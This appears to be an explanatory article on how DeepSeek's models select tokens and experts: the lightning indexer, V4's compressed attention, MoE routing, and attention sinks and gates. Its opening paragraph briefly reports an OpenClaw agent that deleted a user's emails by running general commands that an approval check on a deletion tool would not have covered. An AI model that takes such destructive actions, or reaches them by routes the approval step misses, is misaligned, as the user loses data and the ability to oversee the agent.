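An approval step can block only the actions it covers. Yue's agent deleted emails by running general commands, so a check on a dedicated deletion tool would not have stopped it. OpenClaw has an approval system for commands, but users can allow all commands in advance, and it is unclear how Yue had set hers. Version 2026.2.24 also fixed a flaw in that system by making the text shown for approval match the full command, so that a user can't unknowingly approve something else.

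The user also has to read what they approve, which is difficult with hundreds of emails. Anthropic's *Clean up promotional emails*, a guide to a similar task, suggests having Claude list the emails by sender for review before deleting any. It says Claude "only takes action when you confirm", but doesn't specify whether software enforces this or the model has to remember it.

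## DeepSeek's models, which select tokens and experts by design

Compaction selects what stays in a model's context before the model runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, has built a similar selection into the model itself. Its recent models receive the whole context, but in many layers each token can attend to only a small part of it. This is called sparse attention, unlike full attention, which gives every earlier token some weight. The same models also use a mixture of experts, in which a router selects the sub-networks that process each token.

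DeepSeek's models select tokens and experts mainly to save computation. With full attention, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. There is much less evidence on whether selection also makes answers more reliable.

### The indexer

DeepSeek first released this design on 29 September 2025, in an experimental model called V3.2-Exp. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), describes a small component called the lightning indexer, which scores every earlier token before the attention heads run. For the current token at position *t* and an earlier one at position *s*, the score is

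$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{j}w_{t,j}\,\max(0,\;q^I_{t,j}\cdot k^I_s)$$

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads. As in ordinary attention, each head compares a query from the current token with a key from the earlier token. Negative matches count as zero, and the weight $w_{t,j}$ sets how much head *j* contributes for this query. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and the attention heads compute their softmax over only those tokens. In a context of 131,072 tokens, the longest that V3.2 accepts, that is one token in 64.

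The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but it uses small vectors and low-precision numbers, so each comparison takes much less computation. All the attention heads in a layer share its selection. *HISA* (2026) points out that the heads receive only the selected set, without the indexer's scores. A token that barely made the selection can therefore still get the largest attention weight.

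### A selection worked by hand

In the earlier example, the parcel is in locker 47, and locker 12 holds somebody else's parcel. Suppose the indexer has two heads, with weights of 1 and 0.5, and keeps two of four earlier tokens. An attention head would give the four tokens scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Earlier token | Match, indexer head 1 | Match, indexer head 2 | Indexer score | Attention weight without selection | Attention weight with selection |
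|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| parcel | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| the | −1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0 |

The indexer keeps 47 and 12. Their weights rise because they now share all of the head's attention.

Suppose the context also includes lockers 30 and 58, which hold other people's parcels and get an attention score of 2 each. With full attention, 47 would still have the largest weight, 0.44, against 0.16 for each of the other lockers. But if the indexer gives 30 a score of 2.7 and 58 a score of 2.6, they fill both places, and 47, with 2.5, gets no weight. The head then divides its attention equally between two wrong numbers, even though the indexer scored 58 only 0.1 higher than 47.

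*Stratified Sparse Attention* (2026) writes the output of a head that reads only a selected set *H* as

$$o_H=\frac{\sum_{i\in H}e^{s_i}v_i}{\sum_{j\in H}e^{s_j}}$$

With full attention, a token with a weight of 0.01 still adds a hundredth of its value vector to the output, which later components can amplify, whereas a token outside *H* adds nothing.

Selection could also help by limiting how much neutral text dilutes the evidence. Suppose the evidence scores 6 and every other token scores −2. In a context of 131,072 tokens, full attention would give the evidence a weight of 0.02. If the head attends only to the evidence and 2,047 other tokens, the weight is 0.59. Selection helps only if the indexer keeps the evidence, and it does little against rivals, which match the query well and so are likely to be selected too.

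### Training the indexer to imitate attention

DeepSeek added the indexer to V3.1-Terminus, an existing model with full attention, and trained it in two stages. In the first, which used 2.1 billion tokens, the model kept full attention and only the indexer's parameters changed. For each token, the developers added up the attention weights from all the heads in a layer and scaled the totals to sum to 1. This gave a target distribution $p_t$, and they trained the indexer to minimise

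$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_t\,\|\,\text{softmax}(I_t)\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the indexer's distribution is from the target and is zero when they are identical. The second stage used 943.7 billion tokens. The developers switched the selection on and trained the whole model, so that it could adapt to reading only 2,048 tokens at a time.

An indexer that imitated attention perfectly would be quite safe for finding a single fact. Fewer than 2,048 tokens can each hold more than 1/2,048 of a layer's total attention, so the selection would include every token above that share. In a layer with 128 heads, a token exceeds this share if one head gives it more than 6.25 per cent of that head's attention. A strong retrieval head could therefore keep the locker number in the selection by itself. The main risks are an indexer that imitates attention badly and a task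 that needs small amounts of information from thousands of tokens.

The second stage, however, compares the indexer with the attention heads only on the selected tokens, and the indexer gets no other training signal. If the indexer leaves out a token that the heads needed, the comparison doesn't include that token, so training doesn't directly correct the mistake.

Selection without such training can greatly reduce retrieval accuracy. *Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding* (2026) limited Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with ordinary attention, to 97 positions. The model produced the first token of the right answer in 27 of 45 retrieval tests with full attention, but in only 8 with selection. This limit was much stricter than DeepSeek's, so the lack of training can't explain the whole difference.

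### V3.2 against full attention

DeepSeek says it matched the training settings of V3.2-Exp to those of V3.1-Terminus to show the effect of sparse attention, and that the two models performed about equally on public benchmarks. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, an outside summary of these results, describes modest losses in performance in exchange for substantial gains in efficiency.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* also cites two independent tests on long inputs. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus on AA-LCR and did better on several measures in Fiction.liveBench. AA-LCR has only 100 questions, so four points is weak evidence of an improvement.

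The comparison is also flawed because V3.2-Exp started from the V3.1-Terminus base model and then trained on about 946 billion more tokens, all in sequences of 128,000 tokens. This extra training could have hidden a loss caused by the selection, or produced the small gain. A cleaner test would give a full-attention copy of the base model the same extra training.

In a separate hidden-sentence test, *MISA* (2026) found that V3.2 with its original indexer retrieved the sentence almost perfectly at every depth in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. When the model had to select whole blocks of 128 tokens instead, it missed some sentences in the middle of contexts longer than about 32,000 tokens. Selecting individual tokens therefore seems to matter even on this easy test.

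Choosing tokens by position alone works much worse. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another family of open models, describes replacing full attention with attention to only recent tokens in half the layers of a 9-billion-parameter model. When the two kinds of layer alternated, the score on RULER, a collection of synthetic long-context tasks, fell by 30.35 points at 128,000 tokens. Using a search to choose which layers kept full attention made the drop substantially smaller.

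DeepSeek's results support the claim that V3.2 is cheaper without a large loss of accuracy. They don't show that it is better at ignoring irrelevant or outdated text, because none of these comparisons varied such text separately.

### When the selection is wrong

A fixed limit is a problem when the number of relevant tokens varies. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) tested this with prompts that contained a list of numbers. Hiding one number from the model's attention raised the error far more than hiding one irrelevant token. With a fixed selection size, the error also rose sharply as the list grew, but not when the selection kept every relevant token. The number of relevant tokens also changes as a model writes. Attention tends to spread more widely when a reasoning model plans its next steps or goes back to an earlier one.

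Attempts to reduce the indexer's computation show how bad selections affect V3.2. Every layer's indexer scans the whole context, so *IndexCache* (2026) proposes reusing selections across layers. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) measured how reuse changed the model's scores on three long-context benchmarks.

| Share of layers with their own selection | LongBench | RULER | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
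| 1 in 4 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| 1 in 16 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −5.6 |
| 1 in 32 | −2.7 | −8.6 | −29.8 |
| 1 in 32, after further training | −1.1 | −6.4 | −5.2 |

The differences in the first row could be due to chance, but all three in the third row are too large to be due to chance. Reading the wrong tokens can therefore lower a strong model's score by 30 points on one benchmark and by fewer than 3 on another, so a good score on an easy test is weak evidence that the selection is reliable.

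Smaller omissions can be harmless. *SPIN* (2026) reports that skipping up to half of the blocks in DeepSeek's two V4 models changed their LongBench v2 scores by at most 2.6 per cent. The effect depends on which tokens the model misses, and attention weights don't fully show which ones it needs. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a sparse method that selects clusters of tokens. Ranking the clusters by full-attention weights restored the model's full accuracy on one retrieval task but hardly improved it on a similar one.

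Researchers also measure recall, the share of the original indexer's selected tokens that a method using less computation also selects. On inputs of about a million tokens, *AttentionIndex* (2026) raised recall from 67 to 90 per cent for GLM-5.3, which also keeps 2,048 tokens. High recall shows only that the two methods agree, so even a perfect copy of the original indexer would miss any evidence that the original drops.

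V3.2 selects tokens separately in each layer and again for every token it writes, so a token that one selection leaves out may be included in another. Some of its content may also be in the vectors of other tokens that attended to it earlier. The model fails to use the token's information only if none of these routes provides it.

### What V4 changed

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Flash with 284 billion parameters and Pro with 1.6 trillion. Both accept a million tokens. They compress the text before attending to it, and they alternate between two kinds of attention layer.

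The first kind, compressed sparse attention, stores one entry for every four tokens. According to vLLM, which develops software for running models, each entry is a weighted sum of eight tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap. A million tokens become 250,000 entries, from which the indexer selects 512 in Flash and 1,024 in Pro. Flash's 512 entries correspond to about 2,048 tokens, as many as V3.2 selects, but from a text almost eight times as long.

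The second kind, heavily compressed attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry, and the heads attend to all the entries without selecting among them. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries. Both kinds of layer also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 of Flash's layers use the indexer and 20 use heavy compression. The first two layers attend only to recent tokens.

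This design gives a token that the indexer leaves out another route to the answer, through the heavily compressed layers. But the token shares its entry there with 127 others. For a block *B* of 128 tokens, the entry is

$$C_B=\sum_{j\in B}S_j\odot c_j,\qquad S=\text{softmax}_{j\in B}(z_j+b_j)$$

where $c_j$ is the content of token *j*, $z_j$ a weight vector computed from that token, $b_j$ a learned adjustment for its place in the block, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number. Nothing in the formula depends on a later question. If a document mentions locker 47 in passing and the question comes at the end, the compression has already fixed how much of "47" is left in the entry. Raschka, in an explanation of the design, notes that it loses some fine-grained history.

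DeepSeek estimates that, to generate each new token at the end of a million-token context, Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation that V3.2 would need and 10 per cent of the memory for stored keys and values. Flash needs 10 per cent of the computation and 7 per cent of the memory. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running models, measured how fast V4 generated text with contexts of 4,000 and 900,000 tokens. Speed was less than 10 per cent lower with the longer context, falling from 199 to 180 tokens per second on one type of chip and from 266 to 240 on another.

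The effect on reliability is harder to judge. On MRCR, which places several similar requests in one conversation, Pro scored 83.5 at a million tokens with maximum reasoning, between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Without reasoning, it scored 44.7. Retrieval was stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined. Before instruction tuning, Pro scored 51.5 on LongBench v2 and Flash scored 44.7, compared with 40.2 for V3.2. But V4 also differs from V3.2 in its training data, its size and many other parts of its architecture. DeepSeek reports no version of V4 with full attention, so these results don't show whether the new attention design caused the improvement.

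V4 Pro found the latest value almost every time in Guo and colleagues' long conversations, so this kind of selection doesn't prevent a model from doing so. But that test didn't include a full-attention version of the model either, so it doesn't show whether the selection helps or hurts.

Selection can do better than full attention on extremely long inputs. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a different sparse design on 10 million tokens. On a RULER task that requires retrieving several facts, Qwen-3.8-27B scored 92 with this design and 72 with full attention. On HotpotQA questions, it scored 35 with the design and 20 with full attention. But GLM-5.3-Flash did worse with a variant of the design than with its usual sparse attention, scoring 55 to 60 instead of 100 on three tasks. The gain evidently depends on the model and on how the selection works.

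### Six experts out of hundreds

V4's feed-forward blocks also use only some of their parameters for each token. Each block contains 256 experts in Flash or 384 in Pro. A router sends each token to six of them, and one further expert processes every token. As a result, Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for any one token, and Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion.

The router compares the token's current vector *x* with a learned vector $u_i$ for each expert and turns the result into a positive score:

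$$a_i=\sqrt{\ln(1+e^{x\cdot u_i})}$$

The model selects the six experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher-scoring experts. Leaving out an expert has a different effect from leaving out a token. The token's vector continues through the residual stream, but the model doesn't apply what the omitted expert learned in training.

If most tokens went to the same few experts, the others would learn little and some chips would stand idle. DeepSeek therefore adds a bias to each expert's score when it selects experts, but leaves the bias out when it weights their outputs. During training, the bias falls by a small step (0.001 in V4) when the expert receives too many tokens and rises when it receives too few. Suppose two experts with scores of 0.50 and 0.48 are candidates for the last place. If the first has been overused and its bias has fallen to −0.05,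 its adjusted score is 0.45 and the second expert gets the token, although the first matched it better. DeepSeek also uses a weak penalty to discourage sending a single text's tokens to too few experts.

### Whether routing follows the context

A router selects experts for a token using only the vector at that token's position. But by the later layers, attention has added information from the context to this vector, so the word "bank" could go to different experts in a text about rivers and in one about loans.

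In the first three layers of V4, DeepSeek replaced the learned router with a fixed rule that assigns experts by the token's number in the vocabulary, so the same token always goes to the same experts, whatever the text is about. The remaining layers, 40 in Flash and 58 in Pro, use learned routers that can respond to context.

Studies of other models have reached different conclusions about what routers respond to. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) lists earlier work that found experts specialised in particular tokens, subject areas, tasks, or units of meaning or grammar. The paper investigates whether some experts specialise in keeping answers faithful to the context, and uses this specialisation to improve performance on context-dependent tasks. These findings can all be true, because a token's identity, its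 grammatical role and the subject of the text all affect the router's input vector. But they don't show how much the routers in DeepSeek's models depend on context, or whether an irrelevant sentence can send a question to the wrong experts.

The router can also choose different experts for the same text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that this sometimes happened between the software that generated text and the software that trained the model. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the router selects. The mismatch made reinforcement learning unstable, so DeepSeek recorded the experts used to generate each answer and reused them in training. This made training more stable, but DeepSeek doesn't report whether it makes answers less sensitive to irrelevant text.

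### Attention sinks and gates

Sparse attention limits which tokens a head can read, but the weights on those tokens would still have to sum to 1. When none of them are useful to a head, in many models most of its attention goes to the first tokens of the input, regardless of their content. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. This is why retrieval heads that miss the evidence often attend to the start of the text.

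V4 gives each head a learned sink instead. This is an extra number $z'$ that enters the softmax denominator without belonging to any token:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}+e^{z'}}$$

Suppose $z'=3$ and the head can read three useless tokens with scores of 0. Together they get a weight of 3 / (3 + 20.1), or 0.13. If a relevant token with a score of 6 is also present, it gets 403 / (403 + 3 + 20.1), or 0.95. The sink therefore lets the head write very little when no token is relevant. But it reduces all the weights by the same factor, so if locker 12 has twice the weight of locker 47 without the sink, it still has twice the weight with the sink.

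Gated attention addresses the same problem by multiplying each number in the head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's vector. A head can then attend to something useless without passing much of it on. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with and without gates, including models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The gates consistently improved performance, and models with the right kind of gate had no attention sinks. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that with gating, the share of attention on the first token fell from 47 to under 5 per cent, that the average gate let through about 12 per cent of the output, and that Qwen3-Next now uses the method.

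A model that puts less attention on the first token doesn't necessarily put more on the evidence. The gate acts after the head has made its mixture, so it doesn't change how the head divided its attention between lockers 47 and 12. To find out whether gates or learned sinks reduce distraction, researchers would have to compare otherwise identical models with and without them on prompts with added irrelevant sentences or old values.
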